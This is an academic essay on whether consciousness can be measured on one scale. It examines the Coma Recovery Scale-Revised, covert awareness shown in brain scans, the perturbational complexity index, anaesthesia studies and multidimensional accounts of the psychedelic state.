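Weaver, Cogan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Change in Disorders of Consciousness Using the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised*, report results in units on a scale from 0 to 100. They found that a patient's score usually has to change by 11 units, and for some pairs of scores by as many as 42, before doctors can be confident that the change isn't measurement error.

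### What the single dimension could be

These results are the strongest case so far for a scale of consciousness with equal steps. They rank real patients, and they make the differences between scores meaningful, which adding up points does not. But they do not establish what property the scale measures.

Most babies learn to roll over, then sit, then stand, then walk. Researchers could score a baby by how many of these things she can do, and the scores might fit a Rasch model well. Her score would show how far she had developed, but it wouldn't show that rolling over and walking both depend on one substance that walkers have more of. Patients recovering from brain damage may likewise regain abilities in a typical order because some abilities depend on others, or because some parts of the brain recover sooner.

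A common cause can also make very different things vary along a single dimension. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size, vocabulary and running speed all increase together, so a factor analysis would probably find one hidden variable that mostly reflects age. Among patients ranging from the vegetative state to near recovery, the extent of brain damage could play the same role as age. Greater damage might reduce movement, speech and attention and also make consciousness less likely, even if consciousness had no degrees.

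Psychologists have argued about this inference in intelligence research for more than a century. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and factor analysis can summarise the pattern as a single factor called general intelligence, or *g*. Some psychologists think *g* reflects one real feature of the brain, while others think it is a by-product of many abilities that overlap or help one another develop. Both sides expect the tests to correlate, so the correlations can't settle the dispute. Páleník expects the dimensions of consciousness to form a hierarchy, which she compares with a popular model of intelligence that combines general and specific abilities. If she is right, a total score would miss differences between patients on the narrower dimensions.

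The difficulty of a response also doesn't always match its diagnostic category. In *Determining the Hierarchy of Coma Recovery Scale-Revised Rating Scale Categories* (2022), Weaver and colleagues used a Rasch model to rank the scale's 29 possible subscale scores by difficulty in 262 patients. Four scores that count as vegetative were harder to achieve than fixing the eyes on an object, which counts as minimally conscious.

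Weaver and colleagues suggest changing the diagnostic criteria, for example by counting turning towards a sound as a sign of awareness. This is reasonable if a response that is harder to regain always requires more consciousness, but a reflex could be hard to regain just because injuries often damage the nerves it uses. They describe a patient's position on the line as an amount of "neurobehavioral function", a more cautious term than consciousness.

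Their later results fit either interpretation. Over four weeks, 115 patients' scores changed by more than measurement error, but 29 of those patients stayed in the same diagnostic category. They may have become more or less conscious within that category, or they may have gained or lost abilities while their consciousness stayed the same.

The unit also depends on irregularities in the data. A Rasch model estimates the sizes of steps on the scale from how often patients pass a harder item and fail an easier one. If every patient who managed a response also managed every easier one, researchers could put patients and responses in order, but could not tell how large the steps between them were. The psychologist Joel Michell calls this the Rasch paradox, because removing the irregularities would destroy the interval scale.

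These irregularities do seem to be real, as defenders of the model can reply, especially in patients whose alertness changes from hour to hour. But the unit then measures how predictable the patients' responses are, and we would need a further argument to connect that with an amount of experience.

### Patients who follow commands without moving

A good fit to a Rasch model can also hide a serious mistake. A conscious patient who can't move will fail every item that requires movement. The model predicts the same failures for someone at the bottom of the scale, so her scores wouldn't look unusual.

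In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who met the criteria for the vegetative state five months after a road accident. They placed her in a brain scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis, then to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. The two tasks activated different parts of her brain, the same parts as in healthy volunteers. Critics suggested that words such as "tennis" might trigger this activity automatically. Owen's team replied that the activity lasted for the full 30 seconds of each task, until they told her to rest.

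In a much larger study published in 2024, Yelena Bodien and colleagues gave 353 patients tasks of this sort while recording their brain activity with a scanner, scalp electrodes (EEG), or both. They also tested whether the patients visibly followed commands at the bedside.

| At the bedside | Brain activity followed commands | No such activity found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed commands | 43 | 69 | 112 |
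| Did not follow commands | 60 | 181 | 241 |

A quarter of the 241 patients who showed no visible response to commands were following them in their heads. Some of the 241 had shown other signs of awareness, such as watching a moving object, so this isn't the share of vegetative patients who are conscious without showing it. A patient who keeps imagining a game of tennis on request must understand the instruction, remember it and keep her attention on it, so she may be capable of more than a patient whose total bedside score is several points higher.

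The brain tests also missed 69 of the 112 patients (62%) who could follow commands at the bedside. Some patients may have fallen asleep or misunderstood the instructions, and some recordings may have been too noisy. So some of the 181 patients who failed both the bedside and brain tests may also have been conscious. Some newer tests, such as measuring the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, don't depend on the patient's cooperation.

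Doctors would miss the 60 patients in the bottom row if they relied only on behaviour, and the 69 in the top row if they relied only on brain activity, so neither test can replace the other. A doctor can reasonably treat success on either test as a sign of awareness. But to put all 353 patients on one scale, she would have to decide how many bedside points to give a patient for imagining tennis.

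### Charts and profiles in place of a total

Many neurologists chart patients on two axes, wakefulness and awareness. A patient in a coma is low on both. A vegetative patient is high on wakefulness but has no apparent awareness. Scott and Carhart-Harris (2019) explain in *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* that, on the standard view, wakefulness depends on systems in the brainstem and at the base of the forebrain, while what a person experiences depends mainly on the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

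The chart helps explain the problem with giving both patients a score of 8 on the Glasgow scale. The man got three points more than the woman for having his eyes open, a sign of wakefulness. She got four points more than he did for obeying a command, a sign of awareness. They would be in quite different places on the chart. Scott and Carhart-Harris sympathise with critics who object to ranking the main diagnoses on a single scale, but they also see practical value in a simple scheme.

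Páleník thinks the awareness axis, which some researchers call *content*, needs much more scrutiny. Its defenders mention how vivid and emotionally important experiences are, but they also link it to separate brain systems for different kinds of experience. Nobody has explained how seeing a face, hearing a tune and feeling afraid could all be positions on one line.

She examines the Ictal Consciousness Inventory, a questionnaire used to place epileptic seizures on the two axes. Its content questions cover dreamlike feelings, hallucinations, déjà vu, sensing another person's presence, and whether emotions were pleasant or unpleasant. Patients' answers to these questions tend to correlate, and a factor analysis found a single factor behind them. Páleník objects that this consistency doesn't show that the questions measure one real thing. The questions also seem a strange way to measure awareness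 in general, since a healthy woman eating breakfast might answer no to almost all of them.

Claire Sergent and colleagues went further, using EEG to profile each patient's brain responses to eight tasks, none of which required moving or speaking. One tested whether the brain responded to the patient's own name, and another whether it detected a break in a longer pattern. Combining the results made it easier to distinguish vegetative from minimally conscious patients. The profile also showed doctors which abilities each patient still had, which a total can't show. This is close to Hohwy's suggestion that doctors should ask what a patient can hear instead of how conscious she is.

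Eight tests worked better than one, but this doesn't show that consciousness has several dimensions. Eight unreliable thermometers are also better than one, even though temperature has only one dimension. Páleník raises a different problem. Each task probably depends on a different set of mental abilities, but it isn't clear that all of these abilities make a difference to experience. For example, a brain might respond to a name without the person consciously hearing it.

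One group of researchers tried to avoid choosing the tasks or the dimensions themselves. They started with brain scans of people at rest and used a statistical method that reduces a very large number of measurements to a few patterns, or *gradients*, that capture much of the variation. They found three gradients, which they interpreted as awareness, sensory organisation and arousal. The vegetative state was among the conditions that affected these gradients.

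The method finds ways in which brain activity varies, but people still have to interpret them. Páleník warns that another kind of brain measure could respond to physical changes that make no difference to consciousness. The same could be true of a gradient that changes after an injury. The label "awareness" is also doubtful. The researchers linked impairment of that gradient to dissociative states, in which people feel detached from themselves or their surroundings but still have experiences. A low position on this gradient therefore can't mean the same thing as a low position on the neurologists' chart.

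## Measuring the brain's echo to a magnetic pulse

Tests that ask patients to do something, such as imagine a game of tennis, can miss those who are conscious but lack the hearing, attention or language to take part, as *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* points out. Another test, which needs no cooperation, sends a magnetic pulse through the patient's skull and records how the resulting activity spreads through her brain. In an article from the University of Liège, Olivia Gosseries, who helped develop the test, calls this response an electric echo.

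Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, turned the echo into a single number, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They started from the idea that every experience is a unified whole but differs from a huge number of other possible ones. They therefore expected that a pulse to a conscious brain would affect many connected regions, which would respond in different ways.

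### From a pulse to a number

Researchers calculate the index in five steps:

1. They hold a coil against the patient's head and send a current of about 5,000 amperes through it for a few hundred microseconds. As Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, this creates a magnetic field that passes through the skull and induces an electric field in the brain near the coil.
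2. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat the pulse more than 100 times and average the recordings, so that activity unrelated to the pulse mostly cancels out.
3. A computer model estimates where in the cortex the activity came from, and a statistical test picks out responses that are unlikely to be chance. This gives a grid with a row for each place and a column for each moment. A cell contains 1 if that place was responding at that moment, and 0 otherwise.
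4. A compression algorithm counts how many different patterns it takes to describe the grid.
5. The researchers divide this count by roughly what they would expect from a random grid of the same size with the same share of ones.

The formula is

PCI = *c* log₂*L* / (*L* × *H*),

where *c* is the number of patterns, *L* is the number of cells, and *H* depends on the share of ones, *p*:

*H* = −*p* log₂*p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

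*H* is 1 when half the cells contain a one, and it approaches 0 as the grid becomes all ones or all zeros. Dividing by *H* keeps a brain from scoring higher just because the pulse activated more of it.

### Compressing sixteen digits by hand

The algorithm in step 4 comes from a 1976 paper by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv. It reads a string of digits from left to right and cuts it into pieces. Each piece grows as long as the same sequence occurs earlier in the string, and ends with the first digit that makes the sequence new. The earlier occurrence may overlap the piece.

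Take sixteen zeros. The first zero is new, so it is a piece. Every longer run of zeros then repeats what came before, so the other fifteen form one long piece:

0 · 000000000000000

The string has a complexity of 2. Now take 0100111010001011, which the algorithm cuts like this:

0 · 1 · 00 · 11 · 101 · 000 · 1011

The third piece is 00 because 0 had already appeared but 00 had not. The fifth is 101 because 1 and 10 had both appeared but 101 had not. This string has a complexity of 7.

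We can also treat sixteen digits as a grid of four places by four moments, and read it row by row. Half the cells in each of the three grids below contain a one, so *H* is 1 and the score is the number of pieces divided by 4.

| Grid | What the brain does | Pieces | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 0000 1111 1111 | Two places respond throughout, the others stay silent | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0110 0110 0110 0110 | All four places respond in the same way | 4 | 1.00 |
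| 0100 1110 1000 1011 | Each place responds in its own way | 7 | 1.75 |

A purely local response scores low because most of the grid is empty and the active part is easy to describe. A uniform, widespread response also scores low because every row is the same. Only the third grid is hard to compress. Its score is above 1 because the formula is meant for very long strings, whose maximum score is close to 1. The formula gives no score for sixteen zeros because *H* would be 0. In practice, researchers can calculate the index reliably only if the pulse triggers a significant response.

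Casali and colleagues saw all three patterns in one volunteer. When he was awake, the pulse set off responses in different areas at different times, and he scored 0.51. During non-REM sleep early in the night, the same pulse set off a brief local response, and he scored 0.21. A stronger pulse during the same kind of sleep activated much of the cortex for a few hundred milliseconds, but he scored only 0.23.

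### Volunteers and patients in one range

Casali and colleagues calculated the index for 208 recordings of 52 people, of whom 32 were healthy and 20 had brain injuries.

| Condition | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 | 0.55 |
| Healthy, in non-REM sleep or under deep anaesthesia | 0.12–0.31 | 0.23 |
| Healthy, under light propofol sedation | 0.34–0.42 | 0.39 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 | 0.24 |
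| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 | 0.39 |
| Recovered enough to communicate | 0.37–0.52 | 0.43 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57 |

The ranges in the first two rows don't overlap, even though some volunteers lost consciousness through sleep and others through midazolam, propofol or xenon. The part of the cortex stimulated, the strength of the pulse, and whether an awake volunteer's eyes were open also made little difference to the scores. The two locked-in patients scored as high as healthy people, though a bedside scale that depends on movement would have placed them near the bottom.

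These results are impressive, but each patient group had only two to six people. The study also used responsiveness to decide how deeply sedated the volunteers were. People can be conscious while unresponsive, as they are when dreaming, so the index needed testing on people who had experiences while completely unresponsive.

### Three anaesthetics and six dreams

In *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine* (2015), Sarasso, Boly and colleagues gave healthy volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine, six people per drug, until nobody could rouse them. They measured how the volunteers' brains responded to a magnetic pulse, and asked them after they woke what they had experienced.

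| Drug | Mean score awake | Mean score under the drug | Reports after waking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | 0.50 | 0.24 | No experiences |
| Xenon | 0.47 | 0.17 | No experiences, though one person vaguely felt something just before waking |
| Ketamine | 0.48 | 0.44 | Long, vivid dreams in all six people |

Under propofol, the response stayed near the coil and soon faded. Under xenon, it was larger than when the volunteers were awake, but it spread across the cortex as one uniform wave. Under ketamine, it moved between distant areas much as it did during wakefulness. All three drugs made the volunteers equally unresponsive, so their behaviour did not reveal these differences.

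The main weakness is that people can forget their dreams or invent them after waking. Sarasso and colleagues think it unlikely that all twelve people who had propofol or xenon forgot everything. That seems right, though some of them might have had brief or faint experiences they couldn't recall.

In the 2013 study, one volunteer scored 0.46 during REM sleep and, when woken, reported a dream. The six people under light propofol sedation all scored lower, between 0.34 and 0.42, but they could still respond to a loud voice or a gentle shake, which a dreamer usually can't. The index doesn't test what people can do with their experiences, so using it to rank dreaming and light sedation assumes that this counts for little.

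### A cut-off for patients who can't report

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, sought a score that separates conscious from unconscious people. They began with a benchmark group of 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious. The group included healthy people and patients with brain injuries who could communicate. Some had been awake, some unconscious, and some conscious but cut off from their surroundings.

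A single cut-off sorted all 150 people correctly. *Beyond the brain* gives it as about 0.31, which was also the highest score of any unconscious volunteer in the 2013 study. The true error rate could still be as high as about 2%, or a little higher, because Casarotto and colleagues chose the cut-off to fit this group.

They then applied the cut-off to patients who couldn't communicate. Of the 38 minimally conscious patients, 36 (94.7%) scored in the conscious range, as did 9 of the 43 vegetative patients. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* reports similar results from a separate group, in which 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 vegetative patients scored above the same cut-off.

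Either the new test or the bedside examination could be wrong about the thirteen high-scoring vegetative patients. By Shea's argument about new tests, the index might be right even where it conflicts with the behaviour that doctors used to rely on. It gave the right answer for people who were dreaming or locked in, whose behaviour is a poor guide to whether they are conscious. But nobody in the benchmark group was in a vegetative state, so applying the cut-off to these patients assumes that complexity and consciousness go together in their brains too. Casarotto and colleagues conclude only that the high scorers "may retain a capacity for consciousness" that their behaviour doesn't show.

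If a patient scores high and starts following commands a month later, the score looks less like an error. *The perturbational complexity index detects capacity for consciousness* (2023) reports that the index can detect this capacity in recently injured patients before they start responding again. But a less damaged brain is more likely both to score high and to recover, so later recovery doesn't prove that the patient was conscious during the test.

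Studies of treatment have the same ambiguity. *Parietal rTMS Induced Changes in Cortical Excitability* tested repeated magnetic stimulation as a treatment for minimally conscious patients. Scores on a faster version of the index correlated strongly with scores on the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, at 0.82 before treatment and 0.89 after. Patients who improved more on one also tended to improve more on the other. This is good evidence that the index tracks something patients regain as they recover, but the bedside scale also gives points for movement and speech.

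Most of these studies tested patients weeks or months after their injuries, but doctors and families often want answers sooner. *Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* describes a first attempt to use the pulse on one critically ill patient who seemed to be vegetative. BiotechHunter's *Measuring Brain Complexity to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness* lists a much larger trial that is due to enrol 120 patients and finish in 2029. It will compare the response to the pulse with the best result from repeated bedside examinations, scans and EEG tasks. This is stricter than comparing it with behaviour alone, though a conscious patient could still fail all of those tests.

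### What else can change the score

Some errors come from the recording. A pulse aimed at badly damaged cortex may produce no response, even if the rest of the brain works well. The pulse can also make scalp and face muscles twitch, which contaminates the EEG. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (2025) stresses that the accuracy of the index depends on signal quality.

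Researchers usually stimulate several places in the brain to avoid missing a response and, as *Thermodynamics of consciousness* notes, keep only the highest score. This is sensible for finding any sign of consciousness. It is less suitable for comparing amounts of consciousness, because a patient tested in four places has more chances of a high score than one who can be tested in only two.

Slow brain waves are another possible source of error. When a signal changes slowly, each moment closely resembles the next, so the grid contains long runs of the same digit and compresses well. A drop in complexity might therefore reflect only slower waves, rather than anything more specific to consciousness. *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function* (2026) examines how an EEG's complexity relates to its autocorrelation, meaning how closely the signal resembles a delayed copy of itself.

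This worry is most serious for measures that compress ordinary brain activity recorded without a pulse. They can also give noise a high complexity score, since random static is almost impossible to compress. PCI mostly avoids this problem because it averages over many pulses. Sarasso and colleagues' results also suggest that PCI measures more than slow waves. All three drugs increased slow activity in the ordinary EEG, ketamine less than the other two, but the scores under ketamine stayed high.

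Differences in score between conscious people are harder to explain away. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found lower scores in people with schizophrenia. They may have unusual experiences, but we have no reason to think they are less conscious than anyone else. In the 2013 study, brain-injured patients who had recovered enough to communicate averaged 0.43, well below the healthy average of 0.55. They might have been less conscious, or their injuries might have made the brain's response simpler without reducing their experience, and we can't tell which from the score.

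### Why 0.6 is not twice 0.3

PCI measures how well a grid compresses, and ratios between scores are meaningful for that purpose. If two grids have the same size and the same share of ones, one that scores 0.6 needs twice as many patterns as one that scores 0.3. But a person who scores 0.3 is probably unconscious, so it makes no sense to say that a person who scores 0.6 is twice as conscious.

Ratios between scores aren't meaningful anywhere on the scale. Unconscious volunteers scored from 0.12 to 0.31, so the highest score was more than twice the lowest, though neither volunteer seemed to have any experience. Alert volunteers scored from 0.44 to 0.67. If the index measured amounts of consciousness, the highest scorer among them would have been about one and a half times as conscious as the lowest, but nothing in the study suggests such a difference between healthy, wide-awake people.

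The index doesn't seem to be an interval scale like Celsius, because equal steps on it don't seem to match equal differences in consciousness. A rise from 0.30 to 0.40 can mark the change from no experience to some, while a difference between 0.50 and 0.60 may only distinguish one alert volunteer from another. Data from the benchmark group can't show how large the steps are, because researchers used the members' reports only to sort them into conscious and unconscious. To calibrate a scale of amounts, they would also need to know how conscious each person had been.

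The strongest evidence that consciousness comes in amounts is that all six lightly sedated volunteers had intermediate scores. Casali and colleagues take this to mean that the index is sensitive to graded changes in the level of consciousness. But a lightly sedated person might drift in and out of consciousness while the researchers deliver more than 100 pulses, and the average of her responses could then be intermediate even if she was never partly conscious. Or she might be conscious throughout but have simpler experiences, which Bayne, Hohwy and Owen would describe as a change in what she is conscious of.

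People in very different conditions can also have the same score. The mean was 0.39 for both lightly sedated volunteers and minimally conscious patients, and one healthy volunteer also scored 0.39 while falling asleep. A healthy person falling asleep differs from a patient with severe brain damage in what they can perceive, remember and do.

Low scores can also come from different kinds of brain response. The index falls if the response stays local or if it becomes uniform. Propofol kept the response local, with an average score of 0.24, and xenon made it uniform, with an average of 0.17. The lower average doesn't show that people under xenon were less conscious, because the two kinds of response compress differently.

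In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) call PCI a proxy for Φ, the theoretical quantity that helped inspire it. They compare it with using a country's gross domestic product as a proxy for its standard of living. Richer countries tend to have higher standards of living, but no formula converts one into the other, and nobody can say how far wrong the estimate is. PCI is a proxy for consciousness in the same sense. Barrett and colleagues add that the results fit other theories, arguably including global workspace theory, so doctors can use the index without settling which theory is true.

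A defender of the index can reply that it can help detect consciousness without measuring how much of it someone has. A smoke alarm measures smoke and goes off above a set amount. Twice as much smoke doesn't mean twice as much fire, and burnt toast can set the alarm off, but people are still right to leave the building. A doctor deciding whether to give an unresponsive woman pain relief mainly needs to know whether she might feel pain. A high score is a good reason to assume that she might, but a low score is weaker evidence that she can't, since the test missed three of the fifty minimally conscious patients in the two studies.

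It seems to me that a unit isn't needed here, but that reply covers only the cut-off. Researchers who say that one patient is *more* conscious than another because she scored 0.45 and the other scored 0.38 are treating a test for whether consciousness is present as a measure of how much there is.

### Several quantities in place of one

Some researchers now use other measures, alone or together. *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* breaks the response to a pulse into separate components and estimates how many are needed to describe it. Responses from patients with disorders of consciousness needed fewer components than those from healthy people. But the components describe an electrical signal, and nobody has shown that any of them corresponds to a dimension of consciousness, such as richness of perception.

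*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* tries to measure consciousness without a magnetic pulse. It assumes that consciousness is a continuum, with xenon and propofol at the low end, then ketamine, then wakefulness. A measure that reproduces this order therefore can't be evidence for the assumption.

Ugail and Howard (2025), in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness Using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability*, measure three properties of brain activity: roughly, how far patterns persist over time, how slow and fast waves interact, and how much the synchrony between regions varies. They combine the three into one weighted score, which raises the problem of choosing weights again. They choose the weights that best separate states they have already classed as high or reduced consciousness.

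Most of Ugail and Howard's evidence comes from computer-generated EEG, with some real recordings of sleep and waking. In one set of simulations, dreaming scored 0.76, waking 0.66, anaesthesia 0.32 and the minimally conscious state 0.29. The index therefore ranked the minimally conscious state, in which people show signs of awareness, below anaesthesia, which usually removes those signs. The scores also depend on which states are compared, because Ugail and Howard rescale each property so that the lowest state gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Leaving out the simulated seizure would change the scores of other states without any change in their brain activity.

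## The psychedelic state, which can score above normal waking

A coma scale gives every healthy, alert person the top score, so it cannot rank any state above normal waking. But some people who take LSD or magic mushrooms describe a higher state of consciousness, and their brain activity scores above normal waking on one common measure of complexity. If all conscious states fell on a single scale, we should be able to say whether the drug moved these people up that scale.

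### Brain activity under three drugs

Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity*, reanalysed brain recordings of people who had taken a drug on one occasion and a placebo on another. The drugs were LSD, psilocybin (the main psychedelic ingredient of magic mushrooms) and ketamine, the last at a much lower dose than the one that anaesthetised volunteers and gave them vivid dreams. Participants rested with their eyes open while sensors around the head recorded the brain's magnetic fields. Schartner and colleagues cut the recordings into two-second pieces and counted the distinct patterns in each, much as PCI does but without a magnetic pulse.

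A signal with fewer slow waves is harder to compress, so the team also calculated a corrected score. They divided each recording's complexity by that of scrambled copies with the same mix of slow and fast waves but random timing. In this table, a large rise means more than 0.7 standard deviations.

| Drug | People | Higher corrected score on the drug | Large rise before correction | Large rise after correction |
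|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin | 14 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Ketamine | 19 | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| LSD | 15 | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The average increase was statistically significant for ketamine and LSD but not for psilocybin. Still, 12 of the 14 people who took psilocybin scored higher, and if the drug had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur in only about one in 77 experiments. The last column is a bigger problem, because nobody had a large rise after the correction. The changed mix of slow and fast waves therefore probably accounts for a good part of the increase.

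Other teams have since found increases too. *The entropic brain today* (Carhart-Harris, 2026) lists two EEG studies with the psychedelic DMT, at least four with ketamine, at least three with psilocybin and at least one with LSD. In the LSD study, the stimulant methamphetamine did not raise complexity significantly, which suggests that stimulation alone doesn't explain the effect. Results from functional MRI have been less consistent. Carhart-Harris, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and proposed the hypothesis his review defends, thinks some of the MRI measures detect the effect poorly.

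Schartner and colleagues concluded that the psychedelic state is an elevated level of consciousness "as measured by neural signal diversity", but urged caution about calling it higher. Anil Seth, who worked on the study, said in a press release that brain activity in this state is less predictable and less "integrated" than in normal waking, according to BPS's *Neural changes after taking psychedelic drugs may reflect “heightened consciousness”*. On theories that require consciousness to be unified as well as varied, a loss of integration would count against a higher level.

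### The pulse test shows no rise

People on psychedelics usually feel more alert and aware. In *Restructuring consciousness*, Gallimore (2015) argued that this feeling is not a reliable guide to how much information the brain integrates, and suggested testing the brain's response to a magnetic pulse instead.

Farnes, Juel and colleagues (2020), in *Increased signal diversity/complexity of spontaneous EEG, but not evoked EEG responses*, measured PCI and spontaneous EEG in ten volunteers before and during a low dose of ketamine. They expected PCI to rise, but it averaged 0.53 before the drug and 0.55 during it, which was not a significant difference. All three measures of spontaneous activity rose, with large effect sizes (correlations of about 0.75).

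Ort, Smallridge and colleagues (2023), in *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness*, found much the same with psilocybin. They gave 22 people the drug and a placebo two weeks apart, and sent pulses into three areas of the cortex. PCI was slightly higher on average under psilocybin, but the difference was not significant in any area. Spontaneous complexity rose significantly only when people had their eyes closed, which fits the weak result for psilocybin in the 2017 study.

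Both kinds of measure put deep sleep and most anaesthesia below waking, but only one puts the psychedelic state above it. We can't calibrate a measure of consciousness above normal waking unless we already know that some state belongs there.

Farnes and colleagues give a reason to trust PCI more: noise affects it less. If independent random noise drove every neuron, a brain's spontaneous activity would be as varied as possible, but such a brain seems unlikely to support consciousness. Both teams therefore suggest that the drugs make brain activity more chaotic without making the interactions between brain regions more complex. But they may have missed a small rise in PCI, and Farnes and colleagues also consider that more variety and less integration might have cancelled each other out.

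The effect of closing the eyes also makes it hard to treat spontaneous complexity as a level of consciousness. In Farnes and colleagues' study, ketamine raised the Lempel–Ziv score by about 0.01, while closing the eyes lowered it by about 0.02. If the score measured how conscious people were, closing their eyes would reduce their consciousness by twice as much as ketamine increased it. Ort and colleagues suggest that the likely mechanism is a regular rhythm of around ten waves per second, which makes the signal repetitive. Closing the eyes usually strengthens this rhythm, and psilocybin weakens it.

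Farnes and colleagues suggest that PCI reflects the brain's capacity for consciousness, while spontaneous complexity reflects how complex the contents of experience are. Carhart-Harris similarly claims that complexity tracks the "felt breadth" of experience. He doesn't deny that consciousness has other dimensions, so a high score need not mean a higher state overall.

The evidence for even this narrower claim is mixed. In one DMT study, people whose complexity rose more also reported richer experiences. But Ort and colleagues found no strong correlation between changes in complexity and any of the eleven kinds of experience they asked about. Farnes and colleagues found a significant correlation only with anxiety.

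### Richer perception and poorer attention

Bayne and Carter (2018), in *Dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state*, reviewed laboratory studies of psilocybin and LSD to see what calling the psychedelic state "higher" could mean. They found that the drugs enhance some aspects of consciousness but seriously impair many of the abilities associated with it, and concluded that "higher" is the wrong description.

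The enhancements are mainly in perception and imagery. *Altered consciousness isn’t higher consciousness* (Farrow, 2018) reports Bayne's view that psychedelics increase the "bandwidth" of perception, for instance by making colours more vibrant. Ort and colleagues' volunteers reported more geometric patterns, imagined scenes and blending of sound and sight than on placebo. These self-reports don't show that anyone saw the world more accurately. As with Michel's clarity ratings, a more vivid red may be a change only in what someone is conscious of.

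But people in the psychedelic state also become worse at paying attention, making decisions and thinking abstractly. Farrow gives the example of trouble understanding proverbs. In *Psilocybin links binocular rivalry switch rate to attention and subjective arousal levels*, Carter, Hasler and colleagues (2007) tested ten volunteers on binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and people's experience switches between the two. Psilocybin slowed the switching and made the volunteers see a mixture of the images more of the time.

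The same volunteers also took psilocybin after ketanserin, a drug that blocks one of the serotonin receptors on which psilocybin acts. Ketanserin prevented most of the hallucination-like effects, but not the slower switching or the loss of alertness that accompanied it. Removing one group of effects while the other remained is better evidence for separate dimensions than a list of gains and losses would be.

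Scott and Carhart-Harris mention tentative evidence that people think more flexibly on psychedelics, though they hesitate to infer that people think better. People may also feel at one with their surroundings or lose their normal sense of time, and it is hard to see why either change would make the state higher or lower than ordinary waking.

### Can the gains and losses be added up?

Fortier-Davy and Millière (2020), in *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states*, agree with Bayne and Carter that consciousness has many dimensions, but they find a gap in the argument. Bayne and Carter seem to assume that the psychedelic state would be higher than waking only if it scored higher on every dimension. Fortier-Davy and Millière think this leads to a dilemma:

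- If the dimensions can't be compared, scoring higher on all of them wouldn't show anything about an overall level. Alice may be richer and taller than Bob and have higher blood pressure, but there is no overall quantity of which she has more.
- If they can be compared, a large gain on one could outweigh a small loss on another. Alice may be much happier than Bob and in much better mental health but find slightly less meaning in life, and still have greater well-being overall.

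I think D'Ambrosio and Hedden's idea of several admissible rules offers a middle way between the two. A state that was ahead on everything would be definitely higher, but Bayne and Carter could still say that the psychedelic state, which gains in some ways and loses in others, is not definitely higher than waking. They would also have to show that the gains aren't so large, or the losses so small, that every admissible rule ranks the psychedelic state higher.

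Fortier-Davy and Millière also doubt that there is one psychedelic state to rank. At 25 to 75 micrograms of LSD, the world generally feels strange but looks undistorted. At 75 to 150, real objects seem to change shape, and above that people may see things that aren't there. Very high doses can make perception poorer rather than richer. One person who had taken about 500 micrograms wrote that everything turned black and red and that they could barely see. Effects can also change within minutes. A high dose of DMT, for example, can first produce strong bodily sensations and then abruptly remove all feeling of having a body. A profile with several dimensions can record these differences, so Fortier-Davy and Millière count them in favour of Bayne and Carter's general approach.

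They then ask how to choose the dimensions. Bayne and Carter use three, but a fourth, for how real things seem, might help distinguish LSD from drugs that cause a different kind of hallucination. An existing dimension might also need splitting. In *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* (2018), Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues separate the sense of having a body from the sense of having a life story, and argue that drugs and meditation can disrupt either one to different degrees. It is unclear whether there is a correct number of dimensions or the number depends on how fine a classification researchers want.

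### Eleven scales for an altered state

Researchers who study psychedelics already have a standard list of dimensions. The Altered States of Consciousness questionnaire contains 94 statements, such as "I saw things I knew were not real". People answer each by marking a line from "No, not more than usual" to "Yes, much more than usual", which is scored from 0 to 100.

The questionnaire originally grouped its statements into five broad dimensions, including "oceanic boundlessness" and "dread of ego dissolution". In 2010 Erich Studerus, Alex Gamma and Franz Vollenweider analysed answers from 591 experiences with psilocybin, ketamine or MDMA. Using factor analysis, they arrived at eleven narrower scales:

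- unity, spiritual experience, bliss and insight
- feeling detached from the body, impaired thinking and control, and anxiety
- simple imagery, complex imagery, blending of sound and sight, and changes in what things seem to mean

In Ort and colleagues' study, psilocybin significantly raised ten of the eleven scores, all except anxiety. The setting may partly explain the exception, since the researchers had dimmed the lights and put on nature scenes and gentle music. Farnes and colleagues' volunteers, who took ketamine, scored highest on detachment from the body and the two kinds of imagery, and lowest on anxiety.

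Researchers often average the answers into one score for the strength of the experience. These two people, whose scores are invented, have the same average across four of the scales:

| Scale | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 70 | 10 |
| Complex imagery | 60 | 20 |
| Impaired thinking and control | 15 | 55 |
| Anxiety | 5 | 65 |
| Average | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The first person enjoyed watching imaginary landscapes, and the second was frightened and confused. The average measures how far each was from normal, but we can't use it to determine which was more conscious, because muddled thinking and insight both raise it.

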